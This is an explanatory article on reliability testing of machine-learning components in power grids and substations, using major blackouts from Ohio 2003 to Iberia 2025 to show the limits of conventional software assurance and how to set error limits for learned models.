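# Reliability testing of machine learning in power grids and substations

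## How machine learning reaches grid equipment

Reliability testing of machine learning in power grids determines how often a learned model errs, under which conditions, and how its errors affect electrical equipment. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to example data, rather than from rules written by an engineer as in ordinary software. Utilities and grid operators use learned models to forecast demand and pick out ageing equipment for repair, and at least one manufacturer has built a small one into a device that helps control circuit breakers. How much testing a model needs depends largely on what checks its output goes through before it can affect the equipment.

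### Lines, breakers and relays

Generators feed the grid through transformers that raise the voltage to hundreds of kilovolts. At a higher voltage, the same power needs less current, and the heat lost in a line grows with the square of the current. Transmission lines carry the power to substations, fenced sites where lines meet at heavy conductors called busbars and other transformers lower the voltage for local circuits. A line normally has three conductors, or phases, whose voltages alternate a third of a cycle apart. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid and 20 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid.

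An electrical fault is a short circuit or similar abnormal connection, such as a branch lying across two conductors. The current can jump to many times its normal value, enough to melt metal or burst a transformer tank. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt that current. It opens when it receives a trip signal from a protection relay, a device that detects faults by measuring voltage and current. A distance relay, a common type on transmission lines, divides voltage by current to get an impedance. Impedance grows with the length of line between the relay and the fault, so a low value means a nearby fault. Engineers typically set the relay to trip the breaker immediately for faults on the first 80 or 90% of the line and after a delay for faults farther away, which gives a closer relay time to act first.

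A relay can fail by disconnecting a line that has no fault (a false trip) or by leaving a real fault connected (a missed trip). In protection engineering, security means avoiding false trips and dependability means avoiding missed trips. Improving one usually reduces the other, so a faster or more sensitive relay also tends to trip falsely more often. Equipment defects develop more slowly than faults. For example, insulation inside a transformer can deteriorate over months. A defect may eventually cause an electrical fault, but until then a relay usually has nothing to detect.

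### What the control room calculates

Every few seconds the control room receives voltages, power flows and breaker positions from the substations. Some of these measurements are missing or wrong. Software therefore runs a state estimation, which finds the set of voltages x across the network that best fits all the measurements together. In its usual form it minimises

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value that the physics of the network would give for it, and σᵢ is the instrument's expected error. A measurement that stays far from its calculated value is suspect.

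The estimate then feeds the optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's physical limits. At every point in the network, the power generated and arriving must equal the power consumed and leaving. No line may exceed its rating, the most current it can safely carry, and voltages must stay near their nominal value, defined as 1 per unit (pu), often between 0.95 and 1.05 pu.

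Operators also have to keep the grid within its limits after the sudden loss of any one line, transformer or generator, which engineers call the N-1 rule. The calculation has to repeat those limits for each possible loss, which takes a lot of computing on a large grid. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, has to restrict how many such studies it runs in real time because they take so long, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). These slow calculations are an obvious use for a surrogate model, a learned model that quickly approximates them.

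### Learned components and conventional automation

Grid equipment ran automatically on fixed rules long before machine learning. Under such rules, relays trip, breakers reclose after a lightning strike, and transformers adjust their voltage ratio. The boundary between these rules and machine learning is less sharp than it looks, according to the relay committee (PSRC) of the engineering society IEEE. Its *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023) describes practically every relay as already a classifier with two classes, fault and no fault. The relay computes a feature of the waveform and compares it with a threshold. A textbook rule might be that there is a fault if the current exceeds 2 pu.

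An engineer derives the 2 pu threshold from circuit physics, system studies and experience, and a colleague can check the derivation. A neural network learns its boundary from training examples, often using quantities that no longer correspond to anything physical, and a colleague can check it only by testing it on cases. PSRC asked anyone proposing to replace the threshold with a network why the network should do better if it uses the same features as the relay, and why abstract features should be expected to work if it uses those instead. The committee still favoured learned methods as a complement to conventional protection where the physical models are imprecise or missing, but it complained that many published papers skip the justification.

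In this industry, "AI" can refer to expert systems made of hand-written rules, or to search programs that try thousands of candidate settings, as well as to machine learning. Neither of the first two necessarily involves training data, so a tester who hears that a product "uses AI" should probably ask which kind before planning anything.

### Advice, settings and trips

A model's output can reach equipment through a person who reads it, as a setting that software sends to a device, or as a direct command to a breaker. The time available to catch an error shrinks with each of these routes, from months for the first to milliseconds for the last.

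Machine learning that advises people on maintenance leaves the most time to catch an error. CenterPoint Energy, a Houston utility, is combining sensor readings, laser scans and inspection records to judge which equipment carries the most risk, its strategy director Paul Mathew told a conference covered by T&D World (2026). If such a ranking places a deteriorating transformer too low, crews work elsewhere while its insulation gets worse. Months later the insulation may fail, causing a short circuit inside the transformer that can set its oil on fire. Forecasts leave less time. ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast the energy stored in batteries across Texas, for the next two hours in five-minute steps as well as for the next day and week. If the day-ahead forecast for the evening is too high, operators might leave idle a gas unit that needs hours to start. The batteries could then run out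 as demand peaks, and if reserves cannot fill the gap, operators have to disconnect customers.

Errors may go unnoticed even when there is time to catch them. Wrong input data causes most of the pricing anomalies in ERCOT's real-time market, and the operator screens for them with hand-written rules. ERCOT acknowledged that some of the errors could go undetected for more than six months.

An error in a setting sent to a device must be caught within seconds to minutes. The setting may be a generator's output target, a battery's charging command or a transformer's voltage ratio. An operator might notice a bad value on a display, but the realistic safeguard is other software that checks it against limits. A wrong voltage target takes effect within seconds, whereas an overloaded transformer heats slowly because of its mass of oil and may tolerate the overload for some time, though its insulation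 ages faster.

A wrong relay setting can remain harmless for years until a fault exposes it. PSRC described a case in Colombia where a short circuit on a 115-kilovolt busbar blacked out part of the grid and a relay facing the fault did not trip. The owner found that its protection study contained the wrong line length and corrected it to 6 kilometres, which is short enough to make a distance relay hard to set. Engineers then used a search program that scored candidate settings against simulated faults. After 22 rounds, its best candidate scored 50.2% on the program's own performance measure, against 27.8% for a conventional choice. For some ground faults, however, that candidate's instantaneous zone reached past the end of the line. The engineers saw this in the study results and added a 100-millisecond delay to that zone when they adopted the settings. If the program had written its settings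 directly to the relay, the next fault at the far busbar could have caused a false trip.

When a model sends a trip signal directly to a breaker, nobody has time to review the decision. A fast relay decides within a cycle or two and the breaker needs a few more cycles, so the whole sequence often takes less than a tenth of a second. A false trip disconnects a healthy line and shifts its current onto neighbouring lines. If the model misses a fault, the fault continues until a backup relay acts, perhaps half a second later, and backup relays usually disconnect a larger area.

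Of the learned components that PSRC listed as in use, the one closest to this route affects what happens just after a trip. When lightning causes a fault on one phase, relays can open that phase alone and close it again within about a second. *A Comprehensive, Zero-Setting Algorithm to Detect Secondary Arc Extinction* (Clawson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, explains that utilities do this to keep power flowing and the grid stable. But the two live phases induce a voltage in the open one, which can sustain a weaker, secondary arc. If the breaker closes while that arc is still burning, the fault returns and the relay disconnects the line permanently.

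One manufacturer therefore added a small neural network to a relay to detect from the open phase's waveform whether the arc has gone out. PSRC's example has nine neurons. The manufacturer trained it mostly on simulated arcs and added many real fault records from customers. The relay also runs conventional algorithms, based on harmonics and voltage angles, and combines the weighted results with the network's. In one recorded case, knowing when the arc went out could have cut the waiting time from 1.2 seconds to 0.5. PSRC printed only three fault records as evidence of the network's accuracy. The output was correct in all three, though somewhat unsteady in the one where the arc relit. These records illustrate how the function works but give almost no idea of its error rate.

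### A line rating set too high

A wrong output can pass through many steps before any equipment fails. Suppose three identical parallel lines supply a city. In today's heat and light wind, each can carry 1,000 amperes without exceeding its design temperature. The N-1 rule allows the three together to carry 2,000 amperes, because any two must be able to carry the whole flow if the third fails. Now suppose a learned model calculates the ratings from weather data, overestimates the wind, and returns 1,250 amperes for each line.

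The optimal power flow calculation now allows up to 2,500 amperes. Power from outside the city is cheaper, so it raises the flow to 2,400 amperes, or 800 on each line. Each line is still below its true limit, and no instrument shows a problem.

Then lightning strikes one line and its relays correctly disconnect it. The current in each of the other two rises to 1,200 amperes. The control room compares this with the rating of 1,250 and raises no overload alarm. Each line is actually 20% over its limit and, because heating is proportional to the square of the current, produces 1.44 times as much heat as it would at the limit.

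Over the next ten or twenty minutes the metal warms and lengthens. If it ends up 20 °C above its design temperature, a 300-metre span of ordinary aluminium-and-steel conductor grows by about 11 centimetres. The length of a hanging wire is roughly S + 8D²/3S, where S is the span and D the sag, so a little extra length produces a lot of extra sag. A wire that hung 8 metres below its supports drops by about another three-quarters of a metre. If a tree is too close to the wire, the air between them breaks down and current arcs to the ground. The relay trips the line and the breaker recloses, but the tree is still there, so the relay trips the line again and leaves it open. The last line now carries all 2,400 amperes and will soon fail too.

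The operators could still stop the chain of failures, but they would have only minutes to cut the flow before the wire reaches the tree. They would normally start cutting it after the first loss, because the grid could no longer withstand a second. Even with the wrong ratings, they would aim for a total of 1,250 amperes, which two lines can carry safely.

Every relay in this example worked correctly, so testing the relays alone would have found nothing. The N-1 rule did not help much either, because it guards against losing one element and the model had rated all three too high. Ratings that were too low would have done far less harm, since the city would have burned more expensive local fuel. This difference is one reason to rank a model's errors by consequence before choosing how to test it.

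### In service and in the laboratory

Most of the machine learning that utilities use in 2025 and 2026 is advisory. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) highlights demand forecasting and prioritising maintenance work. In April 2026, Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities and found that inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management were the most mature uses, while planning and system design were less mature (T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments*). Every respondent was piloting or deploying "traditional AI", but that figure combines trials with real use and is self-reported, so it is a poor guide to how much equipment depends on a model. New York regulators have ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of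 AI* (2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses in the state.

By August 2025, ERCOT had forecasts in service for batteries and for large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can vary their demand. Each forecast averages the results of seven learned models, and an eighth model provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. A detector for the pricing errors was still in development. ERCOT listed faster optimal power flow, the use that would bring a learned model closest to generator settings, only as a possibility. It blamed the slow pace partly on models that are hard to explain and on data that is often incomplete or inconsistent. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that by December 2026 ERCOT was also working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections. This use is also advisory and works on a scale of months.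 National Grid has a comparable project in the north-eastern US for siting batteries and solar plants, planning for storms and mapping outages, though the description comes from its supplier's announcement (Air Space Intelligence, 2026).

There is less evidence for learned settings in service, and it comes mostly from the customers' side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* described systems starting to come online that adjust heating and cooling in large buildings, and others that move electricity use to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold European week, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. In separate RAND simulations, the performance of the whole grid began to slip as more grid operators gained AI, because operators without it struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those who had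 it. These results are only simulated, but they suggest that testing one controller on its own may miss such effects.

RAND also wrote that operators have started to use AI to "isolate faults", but it did not name an operator or a device. The phrase could mean anything from locating a fault on a map to directly opening a breaker. In 2023, PSRC gave two examples of applications in use, the arc detector and the Colombian settings program. Neither trips a line, though the committee said it did not know of every application. It classed machine-learning detection of high-impedance faults as still emerging. These faults, such as a broken conductor lying on dry ground, draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect and can start a wildfire. A New York utility demonstrated a neural network for detecting them in 1991.

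Decision support for live operations is mostly at the research stage too. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to assist operators in real time under its Genesis Mission programme (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). The department's Pacific Northwest laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services on systems that combine pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of grid physics. The laboratory will try them on scenarios such as wildfire shutoffs and hurricanes in its research control centre (AZoM, *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*).

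## What outages show about the limits of ordinary software assurance

Conventional grid software goes through many checks before use but has still contributed to several of the largest outages since 2003. Machine learning components are installed in the same substations and often undergo the same checks.

### What the ordinary checks can establish

Software assurance starts from written requirements. One might require a relay to send a trip signal within 30 milliseconds when the current exceeds 2 pu. A traceability record links this requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code, so that nobody forgets the requirement or adds code without a reason. In a code review, a second engineer reads the code and may notice that the programmer compared the current with 2 amperes instead of 2 pu. A unit test runs the function with 1.9 pu, then 2.1 pu, and checks each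 result. An integration test runs the function together with the measurement input, the clock and the communications, because mistakes in timing and units tend to appear when these parts are combined.

These checks compare the program with its requirement, so they will pass even if the requirement is wrong. For example, 2 pu is a bad threshold if a large motor on the line draws 3 pu whenever it starts. The checks do give good grounds for trusting the program on inputs that nobody tried. An engineer who has read the comparison in the code and seen it handle 1.9 and 2.1 pu correctly has little reason to worry about 1.7 pu.

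IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, mostly regulates the development process. Developers must identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them, verify each stage of the design against the previous one, validate the finished system and control later changes. The requirements are stricter at higher safety integrity levels, which grade how rarely a safety function may fail. The standard regulates the process because testing alone can seldom measure the failure rate of software that should almost never fail. Following the process makes careless mistakes less likely, but it does not measure how often the product will fail. At every level except the lowest, the 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

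For relays, the more familiar standard is the IEC 60255 series. A laboratory takes a sample of a relay design, injects currents and voltages from a test set, and checks that the relay operates within its declared accuracy and time. It also exposes the relay to heat, vibration and electrical interference. These are called type tests because they cover a type of relay, not each unit sold. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) attributes engineers' trust in relays to this system of common requirements, dedicated test tools and independent assessment. A type test is good evidence about the design under the listed conditions, but it cannot cover the settings that a utility enters later or the state of the communications link at a given moment.

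### Ohio, 2003: an alarm program that stopped silently

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, with some 61,800 MW of demand. According to the April 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 14:14. The operators' screens still showed data, but no alarm appeared when a line tripped, and the operators did not know that alarms had stopped. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The system automatically transferred the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server and confirmed that it was running, but did not check with the operators that alarms were working.

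Between 15:05 and 15:42, three 345-kilovolt lines, each carrying less than its rated current, sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The load moved to other lines, and just before 16:06 a distance relay tripped one of them, the Sammis–Star line, although the line had no fault. Overload had raised the current and lowered the voltage, so the impedance the relay calculated fell to a value typical of a distant short circuit. The cascade that followed was over by about 16:13.

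The vendor, GE, needed weeks to find the error. Kevin Poulsen reported in *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (2004) that it was a race condition, in which two processes could write to the same data at the same moment. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and GE's engineers reproduced the crash only by slowing parts of the code while feeding in alarms. Customers had by then run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the error.

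More unit tests would probably not have found the fault in the alarm program. It might have helped more to stop the program on purpose during an exercise and measure how long the operators took to notice. The alarm failure was one of several causes. The Task Force also blamed poor tree trimming, FirstEnergy's weak understanding of its own grid and inadequate help from the regional coordinator. An analyst at the coordinator had switched off the automatic runs of the state estimator to correct an error and then forgotten to switch them back on. Working alarms would still have given the operators time to act. The Task Force estimated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout.

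### California, 2016: a frequency that never occurred

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to alternating current in step with the grid. To do this, the inverter's software continuously estimates the grid's frequency from the voltage waveform. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published the official account of the Blue Cut wildfire's effect on solar plants in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The fire reached the transmission lines through the Cajon Pass in southern California on 16 August 2016. It caused 15 faults that day, and the relays cleared all of them normally. The fault at 11:45, a short circuit between two phases, lasted 2.5 cycles. It didn't disconnect any solar plants, but plants across a wide area cut their output by a total of 1,178 MW.

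About 700 MW of this came from inverters that measured a frequency below 57 hertz and tripped. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. A fault can shift the phase of the voltage almost instantly, and frequency is the rate at which phase advances. In the simplest possible meter, which compares the phase at the start and end of a window of T seconds, a jump of Δφ degrees changes the reading by

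Δf = Δφ / (360 × T)

When frequency is measured over a 10-millisecond window, a backward phase jump of 10.8 degrees makes 60 hertz read as 57. Real inverters use a more elaborate tracking loop, but these were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz, which left almost no time for the disturbance to pass.

About 450 MW more was lost when inverters stopped injecting current as the voltage fell below 0.9 pu. These inverters then took about two minutes to return to full output. Roughly 100 MW tripped on a direct-current overload that the manufacturers had not yet explained when NERC published its report.

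The inverters had passed their certification. NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies at or below 57 hertz, which manufacturers read as a requirement to trip. NERC recommended a review to clarify that the standard only permitted tripping where it was needed to protect equipment. The US electrical code also required solar developers to buy inverters certified under UL 1741. The certification tests followed a standard written for small generators on local distribution networks, where engineers had long wanted generators to disconnect quickly so that they could not keep an isolated section of the network live. NERC described the two sets of requirements as inherently in conflict. An inverter could therefore pass the tests by disconnecting in a way that harms a transmission grid.

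Manufacturers found the frequency error by playing recorded fault waveforms back into their inverters. One model's reading dropped to about 57 hertz, and its manufacturer agreed to make the inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. The event involved 26 solar developments and 10 inverter manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), so a weakness in one model explains only part of it. The local utility and grid operator searched their records and counted eleven losses of this general kind between August 2016 and May 2017.

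The problem recurred in other forms. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers a fire in October 2017, when the inverters measured frequency correctly but some tripped on very brief overvoltages. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from the regional reliability body WECC, lists four more losses of generation in 2024, ranging from 532 to 1,046 MW, some of which included wind farms and batteries.

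### Great Britain, 2019: a wind farm and a train fleet

Lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London at 16:52 on 9 August 2019, and the line's relays cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second. National Grid ESO, then the system operator, described what followed in a technical report that September. The regulator, Ofgem, published its findings in January 2020.

Output from Hornsea One, an offshore wind farm, fell from 799 to 62 MW within a second or so. Its voltage controls had responded to the voltage dip with a poorly damped oscillation, and the turbines' own protection shut them down as the current rose. Ørsted, the owner, then brought forward a scheduled software update. A steam turbine at Little Barford power station tripped because three independent speed signals did not match, and the station's owner could not establish why. Small generators on local networks also disconnected,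 some because the phase jump from the fault falsely indicated that they had lost their connection to the grid.

The losses, which included a gas turbine at Little Barford, reached about 1,690 MW, but reserves were sized for 1,000 MW. When the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, automatic relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. This stopped the fall, and power was back within 45 minutes.

The rail disruption lasted much longer. About 60 electric trains of two related Siemens classes shut down when the supply fell below 49 hertz, although their specification required them to keep running for short periods down to 48.5 hertz. Drivers could restart the trains that ran an older version of the software, but around 30 trains with the newer version blocked the lines until a technician arrived with a laptop. The upgrade had removed the drivers' ability to restart the trains after such a shutdown,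 and nobody had discovered this by testing the new software under a low-frequency supply.

The problem at Hornsea was harder to find on a test bench because the oscillation depended on how the controls interacted with the surrounding network. Ofgem criticised a compliance process that relied heavily on generators certifying themselves and called for closer checks on complex new plants.

### Chile, February 2025: both circuits at once

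At 15:15 on 25 February 2025, breakers opened on both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line carrying about 1,800 MW from the north of Chile towards the centre, although there was no short circuit. The official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), traces the trips to a line differential function. This kind of protection uses a communications channel to compare the current at the two ends of a line, because current that enters but does not leave must be going into a fault.

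The line had two sets of these relays. The differential function in the first set was inactive because its main communications module had failed, while the second set was working normally over a backup channel. When the channel to the first set came back and its relays resynchronised, the differential function tripped both circuits. The second set could not prevent this. If either set alone can open the breaker, a second set protects against missed trips but adds another possible source of false ones.

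The power moved onto weaker 220-kilovolt lines, where it swung violently for about a second before those lines tripped as well. Chile's grid split in two. The south had too little generation and collapsed in about five seconds. The north had too much and lasted about four minutes before high voltages brought it down. The whole system went dark, cutting off 11,066 MW of demand. El Mostrador's *SEC entrega primeras multas por el blackout del 25-F* (2026) reports that the blackout affected 98.5% of the population between Arica and the island of Chiloé.

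In the March 2025 study, the line's owner, Interchile, still could not explain why the function had tripped. The relays had been in service since 2018, and the study found no similar failure at the company's installations in the previous 24 months. *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (AméricaEconomía, 2025) reports that the national grid coordinator told the regulator that staff were on site restoring the channel without a work permit and without having told the control centre. In *ISA acalaró en qué va el proceso en su contra* (Infobae, 2026), the chief executive of Interchile's parent company compared the event to switching off a home router, and said that the communications failed unexpectedly and the protection wrongly treated this as a voltage problem. The regulator fined Interchile about 14 million dollars, and the company said it would appeal. The March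 study is not the final account of the mechanism, because the coordinator released a final audit of the line's protection in November 2025, according to Global Transmission.

A false trip on one line should not black out a country. The regulator argued that studies supported a flow of only about 1,600 MW on the line, according to El Mostrador's *Choque eléctrico* (2026). Olmedo and Espinoza, the coordinator's chair and vice-chair, replied in *Transición energética en riesgo* that the line had run at 1,800 MW since 2018 and that its operation met the N-1 rule. The line could meet that rule and still be exposed, because N-1 covers the loss of one circuit and the relays removed two. In November 2026 a court annulled the fines on the coordinator's five board members because it found no proof of specific negligence linking them to the outage, according to 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026).

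A university team led by Claudia Rahmann examined why the failure spread. Peña, who covered its findings in Diario Financiero in August 2025, lists several automatic systems that did not behave as the coordinator had instructed or assumed. In the south, relays meant to shed demand also cut off small generators, which deepened the shortage. In the north, renewable plants equipped to reduce output when frequency rises did not do so. A scheme designed in 2020 to split the grid into two stable halves was still not in place.

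Neglect also hampered the recovery. Auditors found that the backup control system of Transelec, the main transmission company, was out of service and did not come up for more than 80 minutes, according to Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Apagón masivo de febrero* (2025). One of the control building's emergency generators had not worked since 2019. Nobody had carried out the required tests, which would have exposed the weak power supply, according to audit findings quoted in La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*.

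### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: voltage that nobody held down

Two months later, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal after a cascade of about 90 seconds, and full restoration times of 16 and 12 hours, respectively. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid drops in generator output, and generator disconnections in Spain.

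Reactive power is the part of the flow that moves back and forth each cycle to sustain electric and magnetic fields, without delivering energy. Absorbing it lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the energy they produced, regardless of the voltage. When their output dropped quickly, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

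Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, the operators damped two oscillations, partly by putting more lines into service and reducing exports. Both steps also tended to raise the voltage. From 12:32, generators tripped on overvoltage. Each generator that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped the next one. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes this as the first blackout in continental Europe's synchronous grid to involve such a cascade of disconnections and rising voltage. An operator had to switch in the reactors that could have absorbed the excess reactive power, and there was hardly time to do so.

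Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, emphasised that some generators disconnected incorrectly and that generators' voltage control fell below legal requirements. It also pointed out that every analysis before the event had shown the system meeting all the security criteria. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in that reading, but the analyses matter for testing even if the operator shares the blame, because the grid passed its security studies and collapsed the same day. Spanish rules at the time required renewable plants to keep a fixed power factor and did not require them to adjust to the voltage, so many of the plants that failed to help were following the rules.

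### Code, settings and missing conditions

Sorting these failures takes some judgement, and the Chilean trip cannot yet go in any row with confidence.

| Component | What happened | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm program, Ohio | Two processes corrupted shared data | Code defect |
| Inverters' frequency trip, California | Tripped on a distorted waveform after 10 ms | Met certification; the tests omitted the condition |
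| Voltage controls, Hornsea One | Oscillated after a voltage dip | Unsuitable control settings |
| Siemens trains, Great Britain | Stopped below 49 Hz and blocked drivers' restarts | Breach of specification, in settings and software |
| Line differential relays, Chile | Tripped both circuits on resynchronising | Unexplained in the March 2025 study |
| Wind and solar plants at fixed power factor, Spain | Absorbed less reactive power as voltage rose | Met the rules; the rules omitted the condition |
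| Generators that tripped too early, Spain | Disconnected before their limits required | Unsuitable settings |

Only the Ohio outage clearly involved the kind of error that code review is meant to catch, and review missed it. A simple test against the written requirement would have revealed the train failures. In California and Spain, the equipment would have passed further tests against the requirements, so finding the problem required questioning the requirements themselves, for instance by replaying a real fault into the inverter or examining how a thousand compliant plants behave together when the voltage rises.

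### Which lessons apply to a learned component

Every component in the table was conventional automation, so these outages are not direct evidence about machine learning, but some of the lessons still apply. A learned model runs inside ordinary software, with queues, clocks and servers, and it can freeze as the Ohio alarms did. Accuracy tests on the model will not help if a frozen forecast or a frozen "no fault" looks just like a fresh one.

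The lesson about shared causes probably applies more strongly to machine learning. The two Chilean circuits failed together because they had the same relays in the same state. If a utility installs one trained network in 200 substations, an unfamiliar waveform that causes an error in one may cause the same error in every substation the disturbance reaches. A backup that uses a copy of the same network has the same weakness.

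Repair is the part of ordinary software assurance that transfers least well to machine learning. After the Blue Cut fire, engineers replayed a waveform, found a 10-millisecond setting and changed it to five seconds. They could predict what else the change would affect. Engineers could reproduce a neural network's error just as easily by replaying the same waveform, but they would have no single setting to change.

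The difference comes from how a learned model gets its behaviour. Training chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an example input, yᵢ the correct answer, f_w(xᵢ) the model's output and L a penalty for being wrong. This is the nearest thing the model has to a complete specification, and it constrains the output only at the n examples. If the examples contain no distorted waveforms, nothing in the formula penalises a trip on one. An engineer can still write partial requirements, such as never tripping below a certain current, and test those. But an engineer who knows that the model was right at 1.9 and 2.1 pu has no line of code to read that would settle what it does at 1.7.

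Data therefore serves part of the role of requirements, and reviewers need to examine it as closely as they would requirements, but in protection research they usually cannot. Oelhaf and colleagues cite their earlier review of 119 studies, in which 16% used real-world data, 82.5% gave no access to their data, and more than half did not state the sampling frequency. They found no widely adopted framework for evaluating and auditing protection based on machine learning.

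Retraining can also introduce new failures without changing a model's test score. If the old and new versions of a detector each get 9,900 of 10,000 test cases right, the new version could still fail on as many as 100 cases that the old one handled. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and retest those. Retraining may alter every weight, so engineers have to rerun the whole set of tests and compare individual cases as well as the total. Conventional updates can also remove a behaviour without anyone noticing, as happened with the British trains.

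### Outage records and learned components

It is hard to tell from public records whether a learned component has already contributed to an outage or to equipment damage. The Chilean study classifies its event under two codes, one for a failure in a protection or control system and one for the line differential function. A failure caused by a neural network inside a line differential relay would get the same codes. The university team in Chile also found missing waveform records, wrong data and incorrect time stamps in the companies' failure reports, which would make it difficult to reconstruct any model's input.

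Advisory models leave even less evidence of their role in a failure. After a transformer fire, investigators will look at the insulation and the maintenance history, and may never ask whether a model had ranked the transformer too low for repair. Few learned components directly control breakers, so a short or empty list of incidents would be weak evidence of safety in any case. It would be more useful to know how many learned components are in service, how long they have been running, and whether investigators routinely check them.

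### The comparison with conventional relays

Proponents of learned relays can fairly reply that conventional relays fail too, and that in Chile they caused a national blackout. In recent years, NERC has classed roughly 6 to 8% of protection operations in North America as incorrect, with wrong settings, logic and design among the most common causes. A learned relay that performed better would be an improvement even if nobody could fully explain it, and it is unreasonable to demand perfection from learned relays while accepting a known error rate from conventional ones.

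The principle is right, but the comparison is difficult to make. NERC measures errors as a share of the occasions when protection operated or should have operated, which leaves out the years when relays correctly did nothing. A research paper typically gives errors as a share of simulated test windows, so 99% correct on such a test may be far worse than 93% correct on NERC's measure. A fair comparison would require both relays to face the same faults and quiet periods, with the same measurements. This is difficult to arrange even in careful studies. In a test by Oelhaf and colleagues, a conventional method of locating faults beat the learned ones, but it had richer measurements.

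Conventional relays also have decades of service behind them, and engineers can usually trace their failures to a cause and correct it across a whole fleet. This gives them some advantage even over a learned relay with the same error rate. But their record comes largely from grids dominated by large rotating generators. Solar plants, wind farms and batteries feed different currents into a fault, which can make conventional relays operate incorrectly, so their error rate may rise as the grid changes. A fair comparison would test both kinds of relay under the conditions of the grid where they would be used.

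## Setting error limits and calculating how much testing they need

A learned relay could outperform a conventional one in a fair comparison and still miss too many faults for the line it protects. The tester therefore needs to set error limits before seeing the results. Those limits depend on what a wrong output would do to the grid, how directly the model acts on equipment, and what else would prevent the damage.

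### Ranking uses by consequence

Testers can start from a ranking published by the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) rated eleven grid uses of AI from green, the lowest consequence, to red. Their nine criteria include the size and length of an outage, injuries, equipment damage, cost, and how hard it becomes for staff to understand the system. They rated predictive maintenance green, locating electrical faults orange, and autonomous control of protection red.

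The ratings describe what would happen if someone attacked or corrupted the model, for example by feeding it false sensor data. The severity should carry over to ordinary mistakes, since a false trip does the same damage whether an attacker or a poor training set caused it. But the ratings contain no error rates, so a tester cannot use them to tell how often to expect a mistake. Stewart and colleagues also warned that a use rated moderate at one utility may be high at another, depending on how much relies on the model.

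*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's follow-up, gives reasons for similar ratings. It rates asset monitoring low because engineers review the output and periodic inspections continue. It rates fault location high, even though fault location trips nothing, because a wrong location sends crews to the wrong place and, in wildfire country, may delay switching off a dangerous line.

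Users of the workbook also score nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and add the scores. A total of 15 or less counts as low risk, so a component could score the maximum for injuries, lost load and equipment damage and still be rated low risk if the other six scores were zero. Such a case is unlikely, because a fatal outage also does financial and reputational damage, but it is safer to base the strictness of testing on the highest single score.

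### An advisory use: finding failing transformers

Suppose a utility has 500 large transformers, and about ten of them develop a serious defect each year. A model uses sensor data to list the transformers that crews should inspect. It can only recommend inspections, and an engineer reviews the list. If the model misses a defect, the transformer may eventually catch fire. A false alarm wastes a day of a crew's time.

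Routine oil sampling is the independent barrier, and it continues whatever the model recommends. If sampling catches seven of the ten defects, the other three depend on the model. A utility willing to let one defect go unnoticed every two years can allow the model to miss one in six of the defects that depend on it (0.5 ÷ 3). The false-alarm limit depends on the crews' time. If they can fit in 50 extra inspections a year, the model may raise a false alarm on each transformer about once in ten years.

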